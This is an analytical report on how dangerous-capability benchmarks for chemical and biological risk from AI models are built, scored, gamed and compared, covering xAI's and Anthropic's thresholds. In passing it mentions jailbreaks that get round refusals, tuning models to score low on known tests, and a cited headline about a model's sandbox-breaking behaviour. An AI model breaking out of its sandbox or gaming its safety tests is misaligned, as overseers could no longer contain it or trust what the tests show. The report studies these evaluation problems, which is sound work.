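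If the questions are independent, the standard error of the model's accuracy is the square root of (0.67 × 0.33 / 600), or about 1.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 points either way, so the model's accuracy on the wider population of questions is probably between about 63% and 71%.

Questions in a benchmark are often related, though. Ten questions might concern the same procedure, and a model that understands it will tend to get most of them right. The tenth question then adds much less information than the first. Suppose, for illustration, that the 600 questions form 60 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between answers in the same group. The variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. The margin grows by the square root of that, to about 6.3 points, and the plausible range becomes roughly 61% to 73%. The 600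 questions then provide as much information as about 214 independent ones.

*ChemInsight* (2026), a general chemistry benchmark, groups its 203 questions into 50 bundles, and the questions in each bundle build on one another and get harder. If a model answered half of the 203 questions correctly, treating them as independent would give a margin of error of about 6.9 points. With four questions per bundle and the same assumed correlation of 0.2, the margin would be about 8.7 points. The true correlation could be higher, since the questions are related by design.

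Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models, a more flexible family of statistical models. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question has a difficulty. The difference between them determines the probability p of a right answer: log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty. When the two are equal, p is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher, p is about 73%. The analyst treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, so the result includes the uncertainty from having drawn these questions and not others. The analysis also estimates how difficult each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source.

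According to Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, the report demonstrates the method on 22 language models and three general benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. None of the three benchmarks is a chemical or biological safety test, but the method would apply to one.

A fixed test makes comparisons between models more precise because every model faces the same easy and difficult questions. Suppose the developer's model got 378 of the 600 questions right (63%) and the leading model got 402 (67%). If each model had answered a different set of independent questions, the four-point difference would have a margin of error of about 5.4 points, so it could easily be chance. Now suppose they answered the same questions and were both right or both wrong on 520 of them. Of the other 80, the leader alone got 52 right and the developer's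 model alone got 28. The margin of error on the difference falls to about 2.9 points, so the leader's advantage is probably real, although neither model's own score is any more precise.

### Saturation

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing models when their scores approach the maximum, which evaluators call saturation. If two models score 96% and 97% on a test, the difference may come from a handful of badly written questions. GPQA is close to saturation. The best accuracy on it in 2025 was 93%, above an expert baseline of 81.2%, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index as reported in R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*.

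Safety tests can lose much of their value before then. The Virology Capabilities Test can still separate a model scoring 55% from one scoring 61%, but it no longer helps developers rule out serious risk. Anthropic says that as its models improved on its evaluations, it could no longer confidently rule out that the most advanced one would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. It adopted stricter protections as a precaution, without having shown that the model would provide such help.

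Test designers can write harder questions to separate models' scores again, but a low score on the new test doesn't mean the models have become less dangerous. The AI Index reports that leading models outperform human chemists on average on ChemBench, a well-known chemistry benchmark. ChemInsight, published in November 2026, finds consistently low scores and calls current performance in chemistry unsatisfactory, although eight of the models it tested are recent reasoning models. Both findings can be true because the benchmarks use different questions, but a policymaker who had read only one would have a very different impression of what chatbots can do in chemistry from a policymaker who had read only the other.

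Another response is to change the kind of task. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Crucible* that chemistry benchmarks mostly test question answering and isolated tasks, while research requires chemists to use specialised software and interpret its output. They assembled 1,078 tasks from 18 published datasets, using robotic simulators or earlier measurements in place of a laboratory. Stronger models benefited more from access to tools but still had trouble using chemical software reliably. ABC-Bench similarly tests whether models can complete multi-step tasks in biology. Such tests leave strong models more room to improve and are closer to what a user might want done. They also involve more choices about software and setup, which makes it harder to keep the test the same for everyone.

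### Contamination and overfitting

A benchmark can also fail through contamination, when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Overfitting is a broader problem, in which a developer tunes a model until it does well on a familiar test without improving it much on similar tasks. Fenkell told FedScoop that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and gave this as a reason for governments to have their own.

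In dangerous-capability testing, the two problems can push the score in opposite directions. A model that has memorised WMDP's answers looks more dangerous than it is, but developers also have a reason to lower the score. Marshall and colleagues note that researchers have used WMDP-Bio as a target for "unlearning", a technique that tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. If a developer tunes the removal on WMDP-Bio and then reports a low WMDP-Bio score, the model may still have the hazardous knowledge those questions represent. To check, an evaluator would need questions on the same topics which the developer had not used.

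The most direct remedy is to keep the questions secret. Fenkell said that Scale held out DualChem's data and made sure models had never seen the questions. Secrecy makes the questions harder to memorise or train against, but it also means that an independent chemist would have difficulty finding any ambiguous questions or wrong answers in DualChem. Readers have to trust Scale, which also sells testing services and told FedScoop that it could build similar benchmarks in any field the government cares about. A government body could reduce this problem by letting outside experts inspect a sample under confidentiality rules.

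Benchmark questions are also hard to keep secret. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, which exposes them to the developer unless it agrees not to keep them or the evaluator can run the model elsewhere. Ackerman and colleagues say that B3 avoids contamination because its correct answers are not available online. That keeps models from picking up the answers there, but a developer that had seen the prompts could still commission good answers or train its model to refuse the prompts.

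Designers can instead use material that is too new to be in a model's training data. Scale AI's *SciPredict* tests whether models can predict the results of real experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and draws all its questions from papers first published online after 31 March 2025. This works well for models whose training data end before that date, but a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on the papers and their results. The protection therefore weakens about as fast as developers release new models, so designers have to keep adding questions.

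Refreshing a test takes a lot of time and expert work. For BioTIER, 15 experts with doctorates wrote all 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review and be approved by consensus. DualChem appeared 20 months after Scale and NIST announced their agreement, and the leading developers each released several models in that time. Later versions should take less time than the first, but they will still need chemists.

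Refreshing a test also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. If one model scored 60% on last year's questions and another scores 66% on this year's, the evaluator can't tell whether the questions got easier. Running the old model on the new questions would resolve this, if that model is still available. Alternatively, the designers can reuse some questions from one year to the next and use them to put the two sets on a common scale. The estimates of question difficulty that Keller and colleagues describe would help with this. But models have had the most opportunity to learn the reused questions.

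### When a score becomes a limit

So far, a benchmark score has been one piece of evidence among others. A company or regulator may also want to set a score at which it will refuse to release a model. This is appealing because outsiders can check whether a model is above or below that score. xAI tried this and has since changed its framework several times.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI stated that safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's performance on the relevant benchmarks stayed within certain limits. It had not settled on those limits, but it gave examples of them along with reference scores.

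| Test | Example ceiling in xAI's draft | Reference score in the same draft |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists, 35.4% for the best models of January 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA, on correcting laboratory protocols | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench, on finding errors in protocols | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |

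Existing models had already exceeded the example ceilings on the first two tests. A new version of Grok was very unlikely to have less knowledge of virology than its rivals had in January 2025, so it could only have stayed under 15% by refusing to answer or by having the knowledge removed. Refusals and wrong answers lower the score equally, so the score doesn't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that withholds it, and someone who gets past the refusals could still get the knowledge. A virologist with a legitimate question would also lose a useful tool.

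The version xAI (2025) adopted in August replaced the ceilings with a direct measure of refusal. The company would deploy a model that answered fewer than one in 20 "restricted queries" in an internal set of biology and chemistry questions developed with SecureBio. It kept WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test and BioLP-bench as measures of capability but set no limits on their scores.

This was a more sensible thing to limit, since a capable model no longer had to appear ignorant. But a critique of the framework, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, points out that xAI did not specify whether the limit applied with or without "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. A model could meet a limit of one in 20 without jailbreaks and far exceed it with them. For a separate set of harmful requests, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes measuring the response rate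 under ordinary conditions and under two types of jailbreak.

Even a clearly defined rate of one in 20 can be hard to interpret, because the same average can describe very different models. If a model always answers the same 5% of questions and refuses the rest, the risk depends on which questions it answers. If instead each attempt at any question has an independent 5% chance of success, a person who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of getting an answer. The critique calls such thresholds "near-meaningless", which is slightly overstated. The limit would catch a clearly flawed model, such as one that answered half the restricted queries, but meeting it provides little evidence of safety.

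A December 2025 version of xAI's framework still mentioned WMDP (xAI, 2025). The version that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026) names no benchmark and sets no numerical limit in its section on chemical and biological risks. Under this version, xAI may use public and internal benchmarks, and the final decision also reflects an overall judgement of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were.

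There is a good case for that change. For the reasons above, no single score can justify a release decision, and an overall judgement can take account of saturation, contamination and margins of error. For example, a model that scores 62% against a limit of 65%, with a margin of six points, is not clearly under the limit. But outsiders can't check an overall judgement, whereas they could have checked the old limits, at least in principle. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found this weakness across the industry before xAI's latest revision. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because the thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. They add that when companies revise their commitments without recording the changes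 and the reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a justified change from a weakened commitment.

A company could avoid some of this by using the score as a trigger. If a model scored above a published threshold, the company would have to run a more demanding test or add a specified safeguard, but a lower score would not by itself clear the model for release. Stelling and colleagues similarly recommend matching measured levels of protection to measured levels of risk. The company would still need to update the threshold as tests aged and publish the old value, the new one and its reason for the change.

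## How far can evaluators adapt a test before results stop being comparable?

A published threshold works best if all developers test their models against it in the same way. But evaluators want different things from a test, and one that suits a developer may give a buyer almost no useful information.

### Who needs which evidence

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know the worst that someone could do with it. It will often test a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, and give it good tools and plenty of attempts to judge whether stronger protections are needed. A government that tests unreleased models from several companies wants to compare them, and it may worry about threats it can't describe to the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute was one of three outside organisations that tested Anthropic's newest model before its release, according to Help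 Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

A buyer needs evidence about the product on sale. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two forms of Anthropic's newest model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while approved organisations can use Mythos 5.2, which has looser ones. A test of the underlying model would give the same result for both, so a drug company choosing between them also needs to know how often Fable will block its scientists' legitimate questions. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version, but Help Net Security reports that it still blocks most biology research tasks.

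An academic group that builds a small protein model may have no biosecurity specialist and no budget for human participants. It needs a largely automated test designed by someone else. There are many such groups. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) estimates that hundreds, if not thousands, of biological models are publicly available.

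These users need to know about different things. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, distinguishes the underlying model, the configured system (the model with its prompts, settings, tools and safeguards), the safeguards alone, and the effect of AI on human performance. A release decision may need evidence about all four, whereas a buyer mostly needs to know about the configured system.

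### The argument for tailoring

Batalis and Venkatram say evaluators should decide what to measure before deciding how to measure it. A ready-made test therefore helps only evaluators who have the same question as its designers. Those questions differ because each type of model has different users and raises different concerns. Studies of people are even harder to standardise, partly because expertise varies. RAND researchers also noted that participants in their red-team study devised attack scenarios with a creativity that rigid evaluation methods don't capture. A standard that fixed every step would therefore make such studies look more comparable than they are. CSET concludes that evaluators should fit each test to the type of model and the specific risk.

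The premises are hard to dispute, but they show only that the field needs several tests, not that each evaluator should design its own. NIST could write one fixed test for novices who use chatbots and another for specialists who use design tools, and evaluators would only have to decide which one applied. Human variation is also a reason to keep tasks fixed. If participants already make results vary, letting every evaluator change the tasks as well makes it harder to tell why two studies' results differ.

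In its *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, recommends a procedure for tailoring tests. Evaluators would define a threat scenario, find its technical bottlenecks, and test whether a model can do the tasks that would remove or reduce them.

The washing-powder enzyme example shows why the bottleneck matters. Suppose an amateur has a 90% chance of choosing a suitable enzyme, an 80% chance of producing it, a 10% chance of purifying it and a 90% chance of keeping it stable in the powder. If the steps are independent, the amateur completes all four about 6.5% of the time. A chatbot that guaranteed a suitable choice of enzyme would raise this to 7.2%, while one that raised the chance of purifying it from 10% to 40% would raise the overall chance to 26%. Yet the first chatbot could easily score higher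 than the second on a general quiz about enzymes. NTI similarly argues that, for real risks, higher scores on knowledge tests may mean little if people still lack materials, hands-on skill or laboratory capacity.

But the method depends on finding the right bottleneck. An evaluator who thought that choosing the enzyme was the hard part would test that and miss the more helpful chatbot. The bottleneck also changes with the person, since a professional chemist may find purification routine and struggle with something else. Experts may also disagree on the scenarios. For general-purpose models used alongside specialised ones, the Frontier Model Forum says specialists need to discuss what the threat models are and how far they agree on each one's likelihood and severity. It wants people with laboratory experience to take part, and evaluators to revise their tests as they learn more. Its member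 firms have an interest in the outcome, because a company that chooses its own scenario also chooses which abilities count as dangerous.

### The case for a common suite

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST to develop a standard suite of tests for "capabilities of concern", meaning specific abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm. Government or a third party could supply the suite, so developers would not each have to invent their own tests. The Center argues that a suite would also treat developers fairly, make evaluations more uniform, assure outsiders that a model had met a common standard, and let one body review and update the tests for everyone.

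Letting developers choose how many attempts a model gets can be unfair to those that test more thoroughly. Suppose two developers have equally capable models that each solve a hard task on 20% of attempts. A developer that allows one attempt has a 20% chance of recording a success, while one that allows ten has an 89% chance of recording at least one. The second developer's model would then appear more dangerous, and that developer might have to pay for more safeguards. Fixing the number of attempts for all developers would remove this penalty.

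Without a common suite, many of the developers that Johns Hopkins has in mind would not test at all. Small groups often know little about biosecurity and have little reason to spend money on it, and some may avoid testing because they fear the stigma of a bad result. The Frontier Model Forum mostly represents the concerns of large companies, which can afford to design a test around a scenario. Some of the disagreement is therefore because the two organisations are thinking of different developers.

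The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggests getting honest results by reusing the performance benchmarks that developers already run. Developers want high scores on these to attract users, so they can't easily show a high score to customers and a low one to a regulator. This works only where the useful ability and the dangerous one overlap. Developers don't advertise how well their model would help someone evade a security check, so evaluators would need separate tests for such abilities.

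The proposed suite of tests allows some flexibility. Johns Hopkins wants the tests standardised only "to the degree that is possible", expects general methods to work within classes of model, and accepts that automating tests for so many kinds of model is still difficult. It would begin with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because nobody can test for everything. That is a sensible priority, but a drawback of uniformity is that if the central body leaves out a risk, every developer that relies on the suite leaves it out too.

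### What a common framework can keep comparable

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a non-profit partnership of public and private organisations, took a middle position in its December 2024 response to NIST. It pointed out that a general test is hard to design because chem-bio models have no standard form of input or output. It asked for at least a common framework from which evaluators could build specific tests based on a model's purpose, inputs and outputs. It also wanted evaluators to define what level of capability would be worrying before designing the test. It thought methods for measuring uplift would probably work across many kinds of model, though the test material would have to change.

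Under such a framework, evaluators would compare conclusions instead of scores. Suppose the threshold is that a system lets an amateur purify an enzyme as reliably as a trained chemist does. One evaluator could test a chatbot by giving it to amateurs, and another could test an automated laboratory by having it purify the enzyme itself. Their raw scores would not be comparable, but both could report whether the system they tested had reached the threshold.

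Results from two different tests are comparable only if the tests are about equally strict, and human scores can help evaluators check this. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report on a model's testing that a developer publishes when it releases the model), Anthropic describes a task in which a model designs RNA sequences. Since 2018, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given the task to 57 people drawn from leading US specialists in machine learning for biology. Anthropic set one mark at the 75th percentile of their scores and another at the top score. An evaluator with a different task could set its marks at the same percentiles, but the 75th percentile of students would be easier to reach than the 75th percentile of specialists.

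To compare scores directly, evaluators have to hold far more constant. NTI divides what can vary into the system's configuration and the test procedure, which includes the tasks, the evaluator's access, the effort spent on getting good performance, the scoring, and the baseline. A change in either can alter a score even when the model is the same. For example, setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and evaluators don't always report which setting they used.

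Changing a test's set-up can even reverse the ranking of two models. In the basic version of the RNA sequence design task, each model had two hours of tool use and a limit of a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Opus 5 did slightly better than the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then gave both models eight marked reports from another model's attempts, a 24-hour limit and two million tokens. With these changes, Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on every measure but one.

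Full reporting would explain why those two evaluators disagreed, but as NTI notes, it can't establish that two different methods measure the same ability. Even if two laboratories disclosed every setting, their results might support only a comparison of how well the models did on the tasks.

### When the evaluator can pick the result

A developer that is free to choose the set-up can partly choose the result. Suppose a model exceeds a threshold, but has a 10% chance of scoring below it in any one set-up because of random variation or some quirk of the test. If the developer runs five independent set-ups and may publish whichever result it likes, it has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of getting at least one falsely reassuring score to publish. With ten set-ups, the chance rises to 65%.

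Real set-ups are unlikely to be independent. If all five share the same questions, a model that does badly in one will tend to do badly in the others, and the chance of finding a low score stays closer to 10%. If low scores never occurred together, the chance would reach 50%. Readers who see only the published score can't tell where in that range the developer's chance fell, or that there were other set-ups.

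Adapting a test can bias its results even when the evaluators are honest. A team that gets an alarmingly high score may look for a fault in the test, find one, fix it and run the test again. The same team might not have looked if the score had been low. Commercial pressure makes this worse. The EBRC warned NIST that some developers may rush evaluation to release their tools sooner, and it suggested external evaluators who have to follow defined processes.

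A rule about which result counts can remove much of the advantage. In the example above, a developer that had to report its highest score would look safe only if all five set-ups gave low scores, which would happen once in 100,000 times if the set-ups were independent. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported the highest score on each test from several snapshots, which are versions of the model saved during training. On one of two long virology tasks, that score was 0.802 against a mark of 0.80, so a lower-scoring snapshot could well have fallen short.

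Using a model's highest score from several set-ups produces more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 10% chance of scoring above the threshold in each of five set-ups, and the scores are independent, its highest score will exceed the threshold 41% of the time. That error rate is reasonable if a high score only triggers closer testing, but not if it blocks the release.

Besides selection, poor elicitation can lower a model's score. NTI says a low score can help rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive to that ability and the evaluator made a proper effort at elicitation. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, questions whether the RNA task met the second condition. The human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had a million tokens, which cost $50 at the list price. The reviewers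 estimate that the people had between two and ten times as many resources. At the wages they quote, $150 to $250 an hour, the labour alone would have cost six to fifteen times as much as the tokens, but the model also had a graphics processor, so any such ratio is rough. Their proposal to publish scores for several budgets is better than the estimate, because it would let readers see whether the model was still improving when its budget ran out.

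### Limits on the evaluator's freedom

Evaluators could preserve some comparison by all running a small common core of tasks with the same settings, then adding tests for their own scenarios. The core would also help outsiders check the added tests. If a model did very well on the core and badly on its developer's own tests, outsiders would have a reason to ask how the developer had chosen those tests.

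Anthropic already has something like its own core set of tests. It ran the same automated biology tests on Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. When it added new measures to the RNA task because they separated recent models better, it kept the published thresholds on the old measures. This makes Anthropic's own models easier to compare over time, but it doesn't help anyone compare them with another company's. A core set also becomes outdated, like any fixed test. The threshold for the Virology Capabilities Test is still the human experts' average of 22.1%. Anthropic reports scores of 47% for Claude Opus 4.8, 56% for Mythos 5 and 59% for Opus 5. The scores still rank the models, but the threshold no longer separates them because all three exceed it.

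Evaluators can address selection more directly by recording their choices before testing, as Hong and colleagues did for the wet-lab trial. An AI evaluator could record the threat scenario, the tasks, the settings, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the result that would count as crossing the threshold. A developer that committed in advance to one of the five set-ups would again have a 10% chance of false reassurance. If publishing the record would reveal too much about the test, an outside body could hold it in confidence.

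A developer could still try the set-ups privately and register the one it liked, so the record has to be dated before the evaluator gets access to the model, or at least list the earlier runs. Plans can also fail for innocent reasons, such as when a tool breaks or a model refuses so often that the planned test shows nothing. A standard should allow changes in such cases if the evaluator reports the original plan, the change and the reason.

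An evaluator's reason for leaving out a test is useful only if readers can check it. Anthropic held no expert red-teaming sessions or uplift trials for Opus 5 because, it said, the model does not go beyond Mythos 5. But the two models scored about the same on automated tests, with Opus 5 slightly ahead on some. The evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger came from a small series of experiments in which a model had to plan a protein-design project within limits of 24 hours and $10,000. Mythos 5 ran once and delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 ran twice, at different effort settings, and delivered 17 designs in one run and none in the other. Three runs are weak evidence for deciding that a model needs no human testing, and Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't done the experiments at scale. Outsiders can see this weakness because Anthropic published its reason.

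An evaluator that changes a test also needs evidence that the old and new versions are equivalent. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 says the company updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings, and that the result "maintains parity" with the old one. To support such a claim, an evaluator should run the same models on both versions and decide in advance how large a difference would matter. As with the wet-lab trial, the lack of a statistically significant difference isn't enough to show equivalence.

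Suppose an evaluator will accept a difference of up to three percentage points between scores on the original and updated versions of a test. One model takes both versions of a 322-question test, the length of the Virology Capabilities Test, and gets the same mark on all but 32 questions. The margin of error on the difference is then about 3.4 points. Even if the two scores were identical, the true difference could exceed three points, so the evaluator would need more models or repeated runs. Some of those models should be new, because a new model may benefit from settings that only the updated version supports, even if an old model scores the same on both.

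### How Anthropic judges CB-1 and CB-2

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic weighs several kinds of evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a known type of weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Both definitions follow the Frontier Model Forum's recommended pattern of specifying an actor and what the model would have to do for that actor, and CB-2 also specifies the bottleneck,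 which is scarce expertise.

For CB-1, Anthropic keeps to its earlier precaution and treats Mythos 5.1 as past the threshold, without claiming to be sure that it is. It applies the matching protections, including real-time filters and security against model theft. It treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same way. Under this approach, a developer gains nothing from choosing a lenient test, because it already assumes its model has crossed the threshold. The protections already exist, so extending them to another model costs relatively little.

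CB-2 requires a judgement, and Anthropic used several methods to reach one for Mythos 5.1. In one, experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. None of the experts has yet given any model a 4.

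In a separate exercise with a defensive purpose, five teams, each pairing a biologist with a doctorate and a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included plant-disease specialists, and the other three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell them from the generalist teams, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

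That finding points towards CB-2, because the threshold concerns replacing specialists, but it is weak evidence. There were only five teams, all of them had the model, and the specialists were not world-leading. A direct test would compare generalists who had the model with top specialists who did not. Anthropic gave more weight to failings that appeared across its tests. The model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, was badly calibrated on technical matters, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace a scarce specialist, but still restricted access to some research biology.

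Outside reviewers mostly accept the conclusion. The *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that so much depends on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Those three ratings were so far apart that replacing one chemist could have changed the overall picture. There was even less chemical evidence for Opus 5. Anthropic did no dedicated red teaming on chemical weapons for that model, and all the automated tests it lists are biological, yet it reached a judgement on a threshold that covers both chemical and biological weapons.

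Another difficulty is that Anthropic compares each model with recent ones, and even if each difference is small, the differences may add up to a large change. In June, Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It then found modest gains over Mythos 5 in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the latest decision but asks what higher number would have led to a different one.

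The ratings from the published exercises aren't on one scale, because the Mythos 5.1 exercise concerned a crop disease, while the Mythos 5.2 exercises concerned rare earths and viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic could compare the first model in the series directly with the last if it repeated one exercise unchanged.

The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording focused on assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new wording requires the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists it among the company's updated thresholds. On its face, substitution is harder to show than assistance, and a model that can significantly help well-resourced attackers might have met a test worded in terms of help. The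 change may have been justified, but "does not cross CB-2" could mean something different in documents from before and after it.

Outsiders can check much of this because the definitions, the rating scales, many of the scores and the marks for the automated tests are public. They can see whether the reasoning follows from the evidence and whether a mark has moved. But they can't repeat the most important tests, because Dyno's sequences are unpublished and the public has no access to a helpful-only model. They also can't tell how many set-ups Anthropic tried, or what combination of findings would have changed its conclusion.

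Outside reviewers could close some of the gap if they could see the unpublished data and ask follow-up questions. The *Review of the CB risk determination* recommends this for every major release and says that SecureBio has already done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports. It found no sign that Anthropic had commissioned such an assessment of its chemical and biological judgement on Mythos 5.1. More simply, Anthropic could state on its own, before the next round of testing, what would count as crossing CB-2. One candidate would be a rating of 4 from a certain share of the experts, since the company already points out that nobody has given one.

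### NTI's working group

In August 2026 NTI set out plans for an international group to work on these problems. NTI convenes the group with Concordia AI, and SecureBio provides technical input. Participants come from organisations that develop or run biological evaluations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI says that evaluators in these places have had little technical contact and that differences in method can make findings about the same model look inconsistent.

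The group will use published evaluations to work out which parts of a test have to stay the same for a valid comparison, and which can vary if evaluators report the differences. Where the evidence doesn't support a comparison, it plans to say so and identify the study needed. It will also look at how reliable scores are across repeated runs, different markers and comparable versions of a task. It will examine which abilities matter in known threat models, and what additional evidence a decision-maker would need before relying on each type of result. The first products should include a research agenda, a classification of evaluations and a shared reporting template.

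One planned exercise would be particularly useful for disputes like the one over CB-2. Participants will all decide what the same finding, real or hypothetical, implies for safeguards and release. If they disagree, the group will try to find out whether they read the evidence differently, assumed different threats, or had different rules for acting on the same risk. A common test could help with differences in reading the evidence, but it wouldn't settle disagreements about threats or decision rules.

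The group will not test or certify models, and its guidance will be voluntary. It does not publish its list of members, so outsiders can't judge how much influence the companies under evaluation have over its advice. Its members may discuss only public information, and only in general terms. This makes it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to talk to each other, but prevents the group from exchanging unpublished questions or results. Other organisations will have to run the studies that show whether two tests are equivalent.

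## Why do chatbots, biological design tools and automated laboratories need different tests?

A shared reporting template could help two evaluators compare results for the same chatbot. It would help much less if one of them were testing a protein design tool, because the two systems take different inputs, produce different outputs and could contribute to harm in different ways. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, that capabilities once limited to state-sponsored programmes are reaching new actors for four reasons: AI help with biological knowledge, AI-enabled design, cheaper DNA synthesis and sequencing, and laboratory automation. The first, second and fourth correspond fairly closely to chatbots, biological design tools and automated laboratories.

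Most of the tests in the table below come from Batalis and Venkatram's advice to NIST.

| | General-purpose chatbot | Biological design tool | Autonomous experimental platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | Anyone, including novices | Researchers who can interpret the output | Laboratory staff, or customers who rent the equipment remotely |
| Output | Text | Sequences, structures or predictions | Commands to equipment, then physical samples and measurements |
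| Main concern | Wider access to known methods | New and more dangerous designs | Physical work done for someone who couldn't do it alone |
| Test of the system alone | Question sets, or writing a coherent experimental plan | Accuracy, completeness and feasibility of its predictions | Whether its code is correct, and how many steps it completes |
| Test of the system in use | Uplift over the internet and other sources | Which kinds of expert use it well, and how it changes their decisions | Whether users can get round its safeguards, and whether it speeds them up |

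The columns overlap in practice. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation, warns that the boundaries between design tools, biological foundation models and general AI are blurring, and that fixed categories miss the risks where these systems overlap. Anthropic already asks its general-purpose models to design RNA sequences, and *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) measures how well language models use protein design tools. Evaluators should therefore choose tests by what a system can do, whatever its developer calls it, so a chatbot that can design RNA needs tests from two columns.

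### Why question sets don't work for design tools

A chatbot can answer a multiple-choice question about why an enzyme fails in hot water, but many design tools neither read questions nor write answers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NIST that this prevents evaluators from extending WMDP's question format to biological models.

An evaluator can still test such a tool by turning the question into a prediction. Suppose a laboratory has made five altered versions of the washing-powder enzyme and ranked them by how much activity they keep at a high temperature, from A (the most) through B, C and D to E (the least). The evaluator gives the five sequences to the tool, which assigns each one a score, and compares the tool's ranking with the laboratory's. If the tool ranks them B, A, C, E, D, four of the five are one place off.

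Spearman's rank correlation is a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. It equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of versions and d is the difference between a version's two ranks. Here Σd² is 4 and n is 5, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random guesses would average 0.

The answers to this kind of test are measurements, so they are more reliable than the opinions behind some written tests. But the test works only for versions a laboratory has already made. When a tool generates a new sequence, nobody knows yet whether the sequence works. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks for language models judge harm mainly through natural language and lack software to assess a generated sequence, such as programs that predict a protein's structure or toxicity.

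Adding such software wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it makes mistakes too. Suppose a tool designs 100 enzymes, of which 20 would work. A checking program that approves 90% of the working designs and 20% of the others would approve 34 designs (18 + 16). An evaluator who counted approvals would put the tool's success rate at 34% instead of 20%. Underestimates are more worrying. The EBRC warned NIST that current evaluations still don't correlate robustly with laboratory results, so evaluators could judge a model safe based on inaccurate predictions.

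The surest way to check a biological design is to make it and test it. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) write that researchers still have to do this to find out whether a new sequence or protein works, and that doing it with dangerous designs risks accidents. Evaluators can reduce that risk by using a harmless proxy task that requires the same ability.

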